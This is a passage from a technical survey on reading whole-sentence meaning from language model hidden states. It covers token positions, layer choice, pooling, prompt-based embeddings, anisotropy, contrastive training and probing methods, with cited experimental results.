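| Chat control token | The complete message | The same token, with no meaning of its own | Only chat models have learned to use it, and the state may be about the reply |

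Using the same token for every text matters most for tests based on distance. If one sentence ends in "lawyer" and another in "author", their last-word vectors will differ because of the words themselves. The drawbacks in the last two rows arise because a state can be about text still to come. ParaScopes, a decoding method covered in a later section, relies on this at paragraph breaks. The argument for using control tokens resembles the one for BERT's CLS token, which turned out to hold whatever its training had rewarded.

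In a longer passage, the vector at a full stop can also contain information from all earlier sentences, so it may represent the passage so far rather than the sentence that just ended. One can check this by putting the same sentence after several different openings and measuring how much the vector changes.

### Evidence from punctuation

*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) finds that some of the information about whether a text is positive or negative is stored at commas. The researchers identified a direction in the hidden states that carries sentiment, then erased it at every comma in a set of natural sentences and left the other positions alone. They hadn't arranged for the commas to follow the emotional phrases. The model's accuracy at classifying sentiment fell by 18%, and so did the gap between its scores for the right and wrong answers. The researchers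 estimate that nearly half of what the sentiment direction contributed to the task passed through the commas.

This result passes the use test for sentiment, since changing the states changed the answers. But sentiment is only one number, and a comma's state can encode "positive so far" without encoding what the text says. The other half of the effect passed through other positions, so even a property as simple as sentiment wasn't in one place.

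Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, asked for much more than sentiment. They tried to reconstruct all the preceding text from the states at a single token. For each token they combined its states from all layers into one vector $e_i$, gave this to a trainable copy of the language model, and trained the copy to write out the text that led up to the token. The score is the surprise of the true text given that vector:

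$$C_i = -\log P(w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1} \mid e_i)$$

On fragments of Wikipedia, reconstruction was best from determiners (such as "the"), prepositions and punctuation, and worst from nouns and adjectives. Determiners and punctuation ranked highest in all the OPT, Phi and Llama models tested. Perhaps a noun's state holds more information about the word itself, which leaves less room for context than in the state of a "the" or a comma.

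The score has two weaknesses as evidence for a thought vector. It rewards exact wording, and it doesn't subtract what the copy could have predicted without the vector, which is the comparison the recovery test requires. Because the method mixes all layers, it can't show which one to use.

Razzhigaev and colleagues then deleted the "filler" tokens from the input and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and BABILong-4k, which hides facts in up to 4,000 tokens of distracting text. Without punctuation, Llama-3-8B fell from 43.0% to 41.9% on MMLU and from 38.8% to 35.9% on BABILong. Without common function words, it fell to 36.5% and 33.1%. These losses are hard to interpret because deleting a comma removes a possible storage place but also makes the text harder to parse and less like the training data. When GPT-4o removed only the tokens it classified as safe to delete, Mistral-7B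 scored 31.2% on BABILong, slightly below its 31.4% with all punctuation and function words removed. If the loss came from missing storage places, we would expect the lighter deletion to do less damage.

A better test changes the hidden states instead of the text. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues did this in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025). They trained GPT-2 Small, a DeepSeek model and a Gemma model to answer "true", "false" or "unknown" to questions such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" Then, in one layer at a time, they set the states at full stops and question marks to zero to test whether the punctuation is necessary. To test whether it is sufficient, they kept those states and set the rest to zero.

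The punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in 5 of GPT-2's 12 layers, 1 of DeepSeek's 24 and none of Gemma's. So the claim that models store context in punctuation doesn't generalise well, even across three models with the same training task. The GPT-2 result is also less remarkable than it sounds, because in the last five layers the question mark alone was sufficient, and it ends the prompt. By then the model may have moved what it needs to the last position, which it would have to do whatever token was there.

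A drop in accuracy after zeroing also doesn't reliably show where information is stored. In layer 4 of GPT-2, accuracy was high when every state except the question mark's was zeroed, but low when only the full stops were zeroed. The question mark's state was kept in both cases, so the low accuracy can't mean that the answer was missing. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that the other tokens dilute the question mark, and accuracy did fall gradually as they restored a larger share of those tokens.

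Their swap experiment is more relevant to thoughts. They took the state at the first full stop of one prompt, after "Ben is purple", and used it to replace the state after "Dave is nice" in another. They then asked the model whether Ben is purple. In DeepSeek, the answer matched the transplanted fact about 60% of the time when they made the swap in layer 4, and a little over 20% in the other layers. The effect also peaked at layer 4 in GPT-2, but the swap had almost no effect in Gemma. Swapping the words of the first sentence stopped working at the same depth in both GPT-2 and DeepSeek. This is consistent with the sentence's content moving to its full stop in the first few layers.

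Here a whole, very short statement seems to pass through one vector. But the three models had just been trained on thousands of prompts built from short facts separated by full stops, so the full stop was an unusually good place to put a fact. The result also doesn't conflict with that of Denning and colleagues, because cosine similarity between full-stop vectors can miss a fact that is encoded in only a few directions. The punctuation studies justify including the full stop as one candidate position among others.

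### Middle layers and the last layer

The last layer may be a poor place to look because its output is used directly to predict the next token, so information about the sentence that doesn't help with that prediction has no use there. The earliest layers may also be poor choices, because attention has had few layers in which to combine information from different words.

*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) compared all layers of several models on 32 English embedding tasks, including classification, clustering and judging how similar two sentences are. The models included BERT, the decoder-only Pythia and Llama 3, and Mamba, which isn't a transformer. In nearly every task, an intermediate layer beat the last one. The average improvement was between 2% and 16%, and the best layer was often around the middle.

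They connect this to how strongly a model compresses a text. Put the token vectors of one prompt into the rows of a matrix $Z$, and let $\lambda_i$ be the eigenvalues of $ZZ^\top$. The prompt entropy is

$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

It is zero if all the token vectors point in the same direction, and $\log k$ if they spread evenly over $k$ perpendicular directions. In Pythia it dips sharply in the middle layers, and more so in larger versions. The dip could mean that tokens come to share a sentence-level component, which would help a search, or only that one token has a very long vector. Rescaling all vectors to equal length first rules out the second cause. Compression can't fully explain why middle layers do well, since BERT's middle layers outperform its last layer even though BERT hardly shows the dip.

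The main exception is in vision. Four image transformers, ViT, BEiT, DINOv2 and MAE, kept improving up to the last layer, while AIM, which learns by predicting the next patch of an image, peaked in the middle like the language models. Skean and colleagues attribute the middle peak to training on next-item prediction. This is plausible, but again it doesn't explain BERT.

Newer results suggest that the advantage of middle layers is smaller in some settings. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) trained linear classifiers on the averaged vectors of all content tokens, using nine Qwen3, Llama3 and Gemma3 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and 24 classification tasks in 31 languages. Moving from the last layer to 60% depth changed accuracy by between −1.1 and +1.3 percentage points, or about half a point on average.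 The 1.1-point loss was in the smallest Llama. The choice of tasks probably explains part of the difference from Skean and colleagues' results. Clustering and similarity tasks depend on distances between raw vectors, whereas a trained classifier can ignore directions that a late layer uses for other things.

Odonnat and colleagues got larger gains by reading from a different point inside the layer. They read the residual stream after the model has added attention's output and rescaled the sum, just before the feed-forward network, which is $\text{norm}(h_{\ell-1,t} + a_{\ell,t})$ in the earlier notation. At 60% depth, this point beat the last layer's residual stream by 2.0 to 3.5 points in all nine models. The best depth for it was about 70% in Qwen3 and near 50% in Llama3 and Gemma3.

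The rescaled vector contains nearly the same information as the residual stream, so most of the gain must come from making that information easier for a linear classifier to use. Rescaling before averaging also prevents a few tokens with very long vectors from dominating the average. If a readout from the residual stream fails, it is therefore worth repeating on the rescaled version.

### Why the best depth varies

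The best layer depends on what you are looking for. *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (2026) cites earlier work in which shallow layers suffice for simple tasks while complex abstractions need deeper ones. The topic of a news story is often clear from individual words, but detecting that one sentence contradicts another requires knowing how the words combine.

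The best layer also depends on pooling. *Reading Between the Layers* (Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison, trained classifiers on every layer of 25 models, mostly encoders, with 66 to 581 million parameters. Across 13 datasets, an average over all tokens worked best in the first third of the network in 61.1% of cases, while the CLS token worked best in the last third in 66.8%. For encoder-decoder models trained to produce sentence embeddings, the median best depth on the same classification tasks was 8% of the way through the network with averaging and 83% with the last token.

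Averaging probably peaks earlier than a single position because an average over an early layer is close to a list of the words in the text, which is enough for many classification tasks. A single position starts with only its own token and gets information about the others through attention over successive layers. An early peak under averaging may therefore mean only that the task didn't require understanding the sentence, and isn't evidence that the model understood it early. Only 13.3% of the peaks were in the first third of the layers for tasks that compared two sentences, against 42.2% for ordinary classification.

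Batra and colleagues provide much less evidence about decoder-only models. They tested four small ones, only on multiple-choice questions, and found a median best depth of 54%. Half of those 48 cases used what they label the CLS token. If this means the first token, as it does in BERT, it can't contain anything about the question in a decoder-only model. The scores fit this reading, because an early layer was always within one percentage point of the best. The location of the peak is mostly noise when the differences are this small.

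They also cite *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, by Emily Cheng and colleagues, as evidence that abstraction and intrinsic dimension change systematically with depth. Intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of independent directions in which a cloud of vectors varies locally. One can estimate it by comparing each vector's distances to its two nearest neighbors. A high-dimensional phase can coexist with the compression that Skean and colleagues found, because prompt entropy describes the tokens of one text, while intrinsic dimension here describes the vectors of many texts. A layer where the tokens within each text drew together while the texts moved apart would be a promising place to look for a thought vector.

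Batra and colleagues built a score that uses such geometry to pick a layer without labels. On encoders it gained 1.2 points over the last layer, out of a possible 3.0, but on decoder-only models it gained only 0.1. For decoder-only models, there is little alternative to trying the layers.

### How to run the sweep

Trying every layer at several positions is called a sweep, and each combination of layer and position is a cell. A careful sweep could go as follows:

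1. Write down the candidate positions as rules that apply to every text, such as "the final full stop", along with the pooling, the type of reader and the baseline.
2. Divide the texts into three parts, for training, choosing and reporting. Keep related texts together. If "The lawyer saved the author" is in one part, its passive and reversed versions belong there too.
3. Train a reader for each cell on the first part and score it on the second.
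4. Choose one cell for all texts. Prefer a cell whose neighboring layers also do well, because adjacent layers share most of the residual stream and an isolated spike is more likely to be luck.
5. Score the chosen cell once on the third part, next to the baseline and a cell fixed in advance, such as the last layer at the last token.

A thought has several aspects, so the score in steps 3 and 4 should cover more than one of them. Suppose the topic is easiest to read at layer 8 and the roles at layer 20. Reporting both peaks would show that the model represents both properties, but not that any one vector holds the thought. To show that one vector does, a single cell has to score well on both properties.

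The third part of the data matters more than it may seem. Take 32 layers and 10 positions, which make 320 cells, and suppose that none of them contains anything about a yes-or-no property. Every reader is then guessing, with a true accuracy of 50%. On 200 test sentences, chance moves each measured accuracy by a standard deviation of

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{200}} \approx 3.5 \text{ percentage points}$$

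If the cells were independent, the best of 320 would land about 2.9 standard deviations above the mean, so a researcher who picked it on the test data would report

$$50\% + 2.9 \times 3.5\% \approx 60\%$$

With 320 attempts, a reader that guesses should score at least 60% on 200 sentences in about one cell, even though the chance of this in any single cell is only about 3 in 1,000. On fresh sentences, that cell would average 50%.

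Real cells aren't independent, but if the 320 behaved like only 30 independent ones, the best would still score about 57%. More test data reduces the inflation. With 2,000 sentences and 320 independent cells, the best score would be about 53%. Choosing the cell on data separate from the test set removes the bias.

Published comparisons of layers often have a milder form of this bias. The claim that some intermediate layer beats the last one would quite often be true by luck alone, because it compares the best of many attempts with a single attempt. Odonnat and colleagues acknowledge this by calling their gains at the best locations upper bounds, since finding those locations requires the test scores. Their fixed rule of 60% depth is more useful to someone starting a search, but they chose it after looking at results from the same nine models and 24 tasks, so its advantage may shrink somewhat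 on a new model.

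## Combining many token vectors into one

A sweep over layers and positions assumes that the content has collected at one token. If it is spread out, one can combine the states of all the tokens instead, and even a plain average often makes a better sentence embedding than the last token's state. Another approach is to add a request to the input, such as one for a one-word summary, to get the model to gather the content itself. Both approaches produce useful vectors from models that weren't trained to provide them, but the model doesn't necessarily form those vectors when it processes the text normally.

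### Five ways to pool

Let $h_1, \ldots, h_n$ be the hidden states of a text with $n$ tokens at one layer. Four common kinds of pooling are weighted sums,

$$v = \sum_{t=1}^{n} w_t h_t$$

and differ only in their weights:

- Mean pooling gives every token the same weight, $w_t = 1/n$.
- Position-weighted pooling favors later tokens, for instance with $w_t = t/(1 + 2 + \cdots + n)$.
- Last-token pooling sets $w_n = 1$ and all other weights to 0.
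- Attention pooling learns which tokens matter, with $w_t = \exp(q \cdot h_t)/\sum_s \exp(q \cdot h_s)$. The vector $q$ is part of the researcher's reader and stays the same for every text.

In a 20-token text, position weighting gives the last token 9.5% of the total weight and the first token 0.5%, compared with 5% each in an unweighted mean.

The fifth kind keeps second-order statistics, meaning products of pairs of features. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, used it alongside mean and attention pooling (the next section covers how their pooled probes compared with single-position ones). In the notation above, it is

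$$V = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} (L^\top h_t)(R^\top h_t)^\top$$

The trained matrices $L$ and $R$ first reduce each state to $k$ numbers, so $V$ is a $k \times k$ matrix that one can flatten into a single vector. Without this reduction, $V$ would have almost 17 million entries for a model of width 4,096.

| Pooling | Keeps | Loses |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | What many tokens have in common | Word order, which features belonged to the same token, and single words in long texts |
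| Position-weighted | Mostly the tokens that have more text behind them | Most of what only the early tokens hold |
| Last token | Whatever the model has gathered at the end | Everything it left at other tokens |
| Attention | Tokens that mattered for the task used to train $q$ | Tokens that didn't matter for that task |
| Second-order | Which features occur together on one token | Word order, and whatever $L$ and $R$ discard |

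### Dog bit man

Suppose that each word has the same vector in every context: dog is (2, 0), bit is (0, 3) and man is (1, 0). The mean for "dog bit man" is

$$\left(\frac{2+0+1}{3},\; \frac{0+3+0}{3}\right) = (1, 1)$$

and the mean for "man bit dog" is also (1, 1), because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Attention pooling and second-order pooling fail for the same reason.

Last-token pooling gives (1, 0) for "dog bit man" and (2, 0) for "man bit dog". These vectors differ in length but not in direction, so their cosine similarity is 1, and neither contains anything about biting. Position-weighted pooling gives (0.83, 1) and (1.17, 1), which differ in direction, but the difference is based on word order, not on who bit whom. If "was" and "by" have zero vectors and "bitten" has the same vector as "bit", then "man was bitten by dog" becomes (0.73, 0.60). This is closer in direction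 to "man bit dog" than to "dog bit man", even though it means the same as "dog bit man".

In a transformer, attention can use context to add the missing information to each vector. Suppose it adds a third number, which is 1 for the victim and 0 otherwise. The last word is now (1, 0, 1) in "dog bit man" and (2, 0, 1) in "man bit dog". But the mean is (1, 1, 1/3) for both sentences, so it shows that there was a victim but not who it was.

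Second-order pooling keeps this information. The average product of the first and third numbers is 1/3 for "dog bit man" and 2/3 for "man bit dog". The mean would also distinguish the two sentences if the model had separate directions for "bitten man" and "bitten dog". So contextual vectors help the mean only if the model encodes the combination of word and role in a form that is preserved when the vectors are added. This may partly explain why averaging over tokens didn't bring out the roles in the sentences that Denning and colleagues tested.

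The mean also dilutes individual tokens in long texts. In a text of 500 tokens, the state at the word "not" contributes 0.2% of the average, though the word may reverse the meaning of the whole text. The states of later tokens can also add the negation to the average, but only if the model has encoded it in them.

### Early tokens know too little

In the example, only the last word could carry the victim marker. A decoder-only model processes the first "dog" without access to the later words, which determine whether the dog bites or gets bitten.

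*Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (Springer, Kotha and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the effect on pooling with the sentence "She loves summer but dislikes the heat". A good embedding should place this sentence closer to "Summer is her favorite but not the temp" than to "She loves summer for the warm evenings". But "She loves summer for the warm evenings" begins with the same three words as the original, and the states at those words are identical in both sentences because they can't reflect what follows. Averaging the states therefore exaggerates the similarity between the two sentences.

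The last token doesn't have this problem, but it is fragile. Springer and colleagues built sentences with this structure and found that last-token pooling of Mistral-7B's states picked the right match fairly often. When they appended one random token to each sentence, last-token pooling no longer performed well. The last token also has to get its information from earlier states, which were computed without the rest of the sentence.

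The choice of pooling can change a study's conclusion as well as its accuracy. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, told Llama-3.1-8B not to mention a concept and trained linear probes to detect it in the hidden states. The AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, was 0.86 with last-token pooling, 0.88 with only the tokens associated with the concept, and 0.92 with the mean. The trace of the forbidden concept was strongest in the first few layers and then faded with last-token pooling, but it persisted through nearly the whole network with the mean. That persistence doesn't by itself show that the model carries the concept forward to later tokens, because the mean includes the states at the words that name or describe the concept.

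### Asking the model to gather the content

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Sentence Embeddings with Large Language Models*, found a way to make the last token more useful without training. They put the text into the template

> This sentence: "[text]" means in one word: "

and used the hidden state at the final quotation mark. The method's name is PromptEOL, for "explicit one-word limitation". The next token should be a word that sums up the sentence, so the model has to bring the relevant content to this position in order to predict it.

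With the words "in one word", the vector for the sentence "A jockey riding a horse" was closest to the embedding of "equestrian" among all the words in the vocabulary. Without them, it was closest to "The", because the model was about to begin a longer explanation.

Echo embeddings, a method from Springer and colleagues, address the problem that early tokens can't attend to later ones. The method puts the text in the input twice, as in "Rewrite the sentence: [text], rewritten sentence: [text]", and averages only the states of the second copy. Each token in the second copy can attend to the whole first copy. This takes about twice the computation.

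To check that this works for the intended reason, Springer and colleagues took sentences with identical first halves and averaged only the states of those halves. When the model processes each sentence once, these averages are necessarily identical. In the second copy, the early tokens' states also contained information about the later tokens. The original sentence's average was typically closer to the average for a sentence with a paraphrased second half than to the average for one whose second half meant something else.

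### How much this helps

The usual test is semantic textual similarity (STS). People rate pairs of sentences from 0 (unrelated) to 5 (equivalent), and a method's score is 100 times the rank correlation between their ratings and the cosine similarities of the two sentences' vectors. Springer and colleagues tested Mistral-7B and measured 34.0 for the last token, 57.0 for the mean, 70.1 for PromptEOL and 72.4 for echo embeddings.

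Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReverseEOL*, compared older and newer methods on Llama-2-7B, averaged over seven STS datasets. None of these methods changes the model's weights:

| Method | What it does | STS score |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Reads the plain text | 31.9 |
| Mean | Reads the plain text | 47.1 |
| PromptEOL | Asks for one word | 74.9 |
| Echo | Repeats the text | 75.2 |
| Pretended CoT | Adds "After thinking step by step" to PromptEOL | 77.2 |
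| Token Prepending | Also feeds the last token's state back in at the front | 77.5 |
| MetaEOL | Averages the answers to eight different requests | 78.0 |
| ReverseEOL | Adds the vector of the text with its words in reverse order | up to 79.9 |

PromptEOL and echo embeddings brought the largest gain, and later methods have added about five points. Which of the two is better depends on the model. On MTEB, a broader benchmark that includes search and clustering, Lin and colleagues found that echo embeddings scored 2.7 points higher than PromptEOL with Llama-2-7B and 3.0 points lower with Mistral-7B.

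Larger models don't reliably do better. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, PromptEOL scored 73.2 on STS with the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model and 68.8 with the 66-billion-parameter one. When they trained classifiers on the same vectors, the larger model did slightly better. Lin and colleagues got their best Qwen2.5 result from the 3-billion-parameter model, though the family goes up to 32 billion.

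Models trained for embedding still score well above methods that skip this training. *PromptEmbedder* (Tsai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports average scores for Mistral-7B on a newer version of MTEB: 48.9 with PromptEOL, 43.6 with echo embeddings and 66.3 after light fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues also say that their method doesn't match dedicated embedding models.

A high STS score is limited evidence that an embedding captures a whole thought. Lin and colleagues raised the score from 74.9 to 76.7 by averaging the PromptEOL vector with the vector for the same words in random order. That is about half of the gain from the orderly reversal. Random order destroys the information about who did what to whom, so if adding the shuffled version improves STS scores, the benchmark can't depend much on that information. An embedding could do well on STS and still fail to tell "The lawyer saved the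 author" from "The author saved the lawyer".

### Vectors in a narrow cone

Some of the poor scores for plain states may come from how similarity is measured. Hidden states are often anisotropic, meaning they crowd into a narrow cone instead of spreading evenly in all directions. As a result, even unrelated texts have a high cosine similarity. A few dimensions with very large values can also dominate the similarity score.

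Take two texts with the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1). The second number holds everything that distinguishes them, and there they are opposites. But their cosine similarity is

$$\frac{10 \times 10 + 1 \times (-1)}{\sqrt{101}\,\sqrt{101}} = \frac{99}{101} \approx 0.98$$

because the 10 that they share swamps the difference. Centring removes the shared part. One computes the average vector $\mu$ over many texts and subtracts it from each. If $\mu$ is (10, 0), the two vectors become (0, 1) and (0, −1), and their cosine similarity falls to −1.

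Centring doesn't help if one dimension also varies far more than the others. Whitening deals with this by rescaling the centred vectors so that they vary equally in every direction:

$$z = C^{-1/2}(h - \mu)$$

where $C$ is the covariance matrix of the vectors. This can go too far, because it also magnifies directions in which the states hardly vary, and some of those contain only noise. It also takes many texts. With 4,096 dimensions and fewer than 4,097 texts, some directions show no variation at all and the formula breaks down. And $\mu$ contains whatever the sample has in common. If all of the texts are about the Senate, centring removes the Senate.

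Neither centring nor whitening adds information. A linear probe with an intercept gives the same predictions before and after centring, and whitening affects it only through details of training such as regularisation. Anisotropy is therefore a much bigger problem for tests that compare raw vectors than for trained readers. Anyone who repeats the comparison of active, passive and reversed sentences with cosine similarity should report the similarities for raw, centred and whitened vectors, with $\mu$ and $C$ estimated on separate texts.

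Anisotropy doesn't fully explain poor STS scores. Jiang and colleagues say it is widely accepted as the main reason for them, yet they did nothing to correct it. With one worked example added to the prompt, their best untrained model scored 79.1, compared with 76.3 for SimCSE, a BERT model whose contrastive training is meant to correct anisotropy. Their model was about 60 times as large, so this isn't a clean comparison. A more even spread of vectors also isn't a sign that they hold more content. When Batra and colleagues picked the least anisotropic layer of each encoder, they scored 0.9 points lower than if they had always used the last layer.

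### What contrastive training adds

The best current embedding models start from a language model and continue with contrastive training. In the version of Jiang and colleagues, each sentence $i$ has a partner with a related meaning and a deliberately chosen mismatch. Let $h_i$, $h_i^+$ and $h_i^-$ be their vectors. The loss for a batch of $N$ sentences is

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(h_i, h_i^+)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(e^{\cos(h_i, h_j^+)/\tau} + e^{\cos(h_i, h_j^-)/\tau}\right)}$$

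where $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes near from far. It is small only if the sentence is closer to its partner than to all the mismatches and all the other sentences' partners. With this training, a Llama model of 7 billion parameters reached 85.7 on STS.

A thought vector found after light contrastive training may not have existed in the original language model. Tsai and colleagues used 200,000 examples, far too few to learn English from scratch, so most of the understanding must come from the original model. But that understanding could have been spread over many tokens, and contrastive training may simply teach the model to gather it into one vector, because the loss depends only on that vector. Training through a single vector recreates the bottleneck of the 2014 translation networks.

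Two findings fit this second reading. Springer and colleagues measured a gap of more than 20 points between last-token pooling and echo embeddings in the untrained model, but only 0.7 points after identical contrastive training. The quality of a trained vector is therefore weak evidence of how good the starting vector was. Batra and colleagues found that contrastively trained encoders hold their most useful information in the last layer when it is read from the CLS or last token, whereas ordinary BERT-style encoders peak in an earlier layer. The information seems to end up in the vector used to compute the training loss, though this comparison was between different models, not the same models before and after training.

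The training data also determine what counts as similar. Training for search rewards placing a question near a passage that answers it. "When did the train arrive?" and "It got in at nine" express different thoughts, so vectors that represented only content would keep them apart. Much of the advantage of trained embeddings appears on this kind of task. With Mistral-7B, Tsai and colleagues' method beat PromptEOL by 11 points on STS and 29 on retrieval.

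LLM2Vec is even weaker evidence about the original model because it produces hidden states that the original never computes. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) describes the method as switching on attention in both directions and then training the model briefly. In the resulting model, "Nobody" can attend to the later word "late".

### What a prompt adds

PromptEOL doesn't change the model's weights, so the model can't have learned anything from it. But a prompt can make a model compute something it wouldn't otherwise compute. Similarly, if a person sums up a paragraph in one word when asked, that doesn't show they had the word ready while reading.

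The sensitivity to wording suggests that the state at the end of a prompt is at least partly about the coming word and not about the sentence in general. Jiang and colleagues tried a similar template on BERT, with a blank for the model to fill in. When they removed the full stop after the blank, the score fell from 73.4 to 33.9, although only what BERT had to put in the blank had changed. *Pretended CoT*, one of the prompts in *Simple Techniques for Enhancing Sentence Embeddings in Generative Language Models* (2024), gains two points by mentioning step-by-step thinking that never takes place. *Meta-Task Prompting Elicits Embeddings from Large Language Models* (2024), which introduced MetaEOL, uses one prompt to ask for a sentence's general category and another to ask whether it states a fact or an opinion. The states at the end of such prompts should differ because the model is preparing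 different answers.

The most informative results here come from Tsai and colleagues, who kept the language model frozen and inserted five trained vectors between the task instruction and the text. A small second model produced these vectors from the instruction alone, so they contained no information about the text. With Mistral-7B, the last token's state then scored 65.2 on MTEB, against 35.0 for the plain model and 66.3 for fine-tuning. The original weights can therefore combine a text into one good vector, but judging by the plain model's score, they don't seem to do so without the added vectors.

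Even this isn't certain, because 35.0 is a score for raw vectors, which are mostly compared directly by cosine similarity. The last token's vector could contain a summary that anisotropy hides from that comparison.

### The comparison that would separate these cases

One needs to give the same reader three vectors for each text. Put the instruction after the text, as in "Nobody told Maria the train was late. In one word, this means:". Since attention only looks back, the states within the sentence are exactly what they would be without the instruction. Then take

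1. the state at the full stop, before the instruction,
2. the state at the end of the instruction, and
3. the vector that a contrastively trained version of the model gives for the sentence.

To compare the three, we can train the same kind of simple reader on each, with the same amount of data, and test it on new sentences that include passive and reversed versions. The baseline for all three is a reader that gets only the average of the raw token embeddings.

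If the full stop's vector does as well as the other two, it already contained the summary during ordinary reading, and contrastive training only made the summary visible to cosine similarity. If the vector after the instruction does much better than the full stop's, the prompt caused the model to gather the content. If only the trained model's vector does well, training created it. A poor result at the full stop could also mean that the summary is at another token, so the first vector should come from the best position in a sweep across tokens.

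If the prompt does better, the model could still be unpacking a summary from the full stop into a form that suits the reader. Blocking attention from the instruction's tokens to every token of the sentence except the full stop tests this. If the vector at the end of the instruction still distinguishes who did what, the content passed through the full stop. If it no longer does, the model was probably collecting the content from separate words. This second result is less conclusive, because models aren't trained with blocked attention and may fail for that reason alone. Repeating the test with a different single token left open, such as "train", shows how much of the performance survives without a summary.

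## Training probes for properties of the whole text

Probes, which are small models trained on frozen hidden states, can predict many properties of whole texts, sometimes from a single vector. This is weaker evidence for a thought vector than it sounds, because a probe can easily score well for the wrong reason, and because a list of a text's properties doesn't specify what the text says.

### How to build a probe

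Suppose we want to know whether a hidden state shows that a proposal failed.

1. Collect several thousand short texts about votes. Label each one 1 if the proposal failed and 0 if it passed.
2. Run every text through the model and save the hidden state $h$ at one layer and position, or a pool of several positions.
3. Fit a logistic regression to these vectors and labels:

$$P(y=1 \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

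4. Measure the accuracy on new texts that use other words and other sentence patterns.

Training adjusts only $w$ and $b$ to make the correct labels as probable as possible. Since $w$ has one weight for each number in the hidden state, it defines a direction, and the probe measures how far the state lies along that direction. If a property has more than two values, each gets its own $w$, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

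Researchers often skimp on the fourth step. If "rejected" appears in every training text about a failure, the probe may learn only to detect that word. It will then do well on "The council rejected the plan" and badly on "The bill failed in the Senate". Splitting the texts randomly into training and test sets doesn't reveal the problem, because "rejected" appears in both sets.

In *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) applied the method to a property that depends on the model's memory as well as the text. They gave Llama3-8B questions together with a passage that either supported or contradicted the answer the model gave from memory. A logistic regression on the state at the last position distinguished the two kinds of passage with 90% accuracy. It did no better than chance in the early layers, but the signal appeared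 around layer 8 and peaked at layer 14. This suggests that the model compares the passage with what it remembers, although contradictory passages may also read a little oddly, and the probe could be detecting that instead.

### Ten questions for a sentence vector

*What you can cram into a single vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) is the classic probing study of whole sentences, from a time when networks were still designed to produce a sentence vector. It introduced ten classification tasks with 100,000 training sentences each. In seven of them, a classifier had to identify a sentence's length, which of 1,000 words it contained, the depth of its parse tree, its top-level phrases, the tense of its main verb, whether its subject was singular or plural, and whether its object was. In the other three, the classifier had to detect whether a sentence had been altered by swapping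 two neighboring words, swapping two clauses, or replacing a noun or verb with an odd one ("if it was real or a spoonful").

The table gives accuracies in percent for six of the tasks. "Words only" is a classifier that receives the words of the sentence without their order. The last two columns are for the same recurrent network, first with random weights and then after training to translate English into French.

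| Task | Most common answer | Words only | Average word vector | Untrained network | Translation network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which word it contains | 0.5 | 97.8 | 91.6 | 88.8 | 58.3 |
| Tense | 50.0 | 77.7 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 |
| Subject number | 50.0 | 68.9 | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.3 |
| Swapped words | 50.0 | 49.5 | 50.8 | 70.6 | 73.7 |
| Odd word | 50.0 | 38.0 | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.2 |
| Swapped clauses | 50.0 | 50.5 | 54.8 | 68.3 | 75.4 |

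Probes predicted the main verb's tense with 89.5% accuracy from the translation network's vector and 89.1% from an average of word vectors, so the higher score is weak evidence that the network's vector reflects the structure of the sentence. Conneau and colleagues had kept the test set's target verbs out of the training set so that the probe couldn't memorise them. But in 95.2% of the test sentences, the main verb had the same tense as most of the other verbs, so a probe could get the answer without knowing which verb was the main one.

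On the odd-word task, averaging barely beats guessing, but the network with random weights does as well as the trained one, so the probe's success there doesn't come from anything the network learned. Training helped most on the swapped-clause and subject-number tasks, where it added only 4 to 7 points.

The translation network's low score on word content doesn't necessarily mean that it had replaced wording with meaning. A network trained to reproduce its input scored only 17.5%, although that task depends on the words more than any other. Conneau and colleagues suspect that this network stores the words in a form their probe couldn't detect.

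None of the ten tasks tests for the meaning of the whole sentence. Probes could succeed at all of them using vectors that don't distinguish "The lawyer saved the author" from "The author saved the lawyer", since the two sentences have the same length, tense, phrase structure, and subject and object number.

### Is it the vector or the probe?

A flexible probe can learn a task by itself instead of reading the answer from the vector. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. Their real task was to label each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. For the *control task*, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same in all sentences, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. A language model has no reason to learn such labels, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. The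 difference between the two accuracies is the probe's *selectivity*:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

A linear probe on the hidden states of ELMo, a recurrent language model, scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. We therefore learn very little about ELMo from the extra 0.1 points of accuracy. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units raised the selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy.

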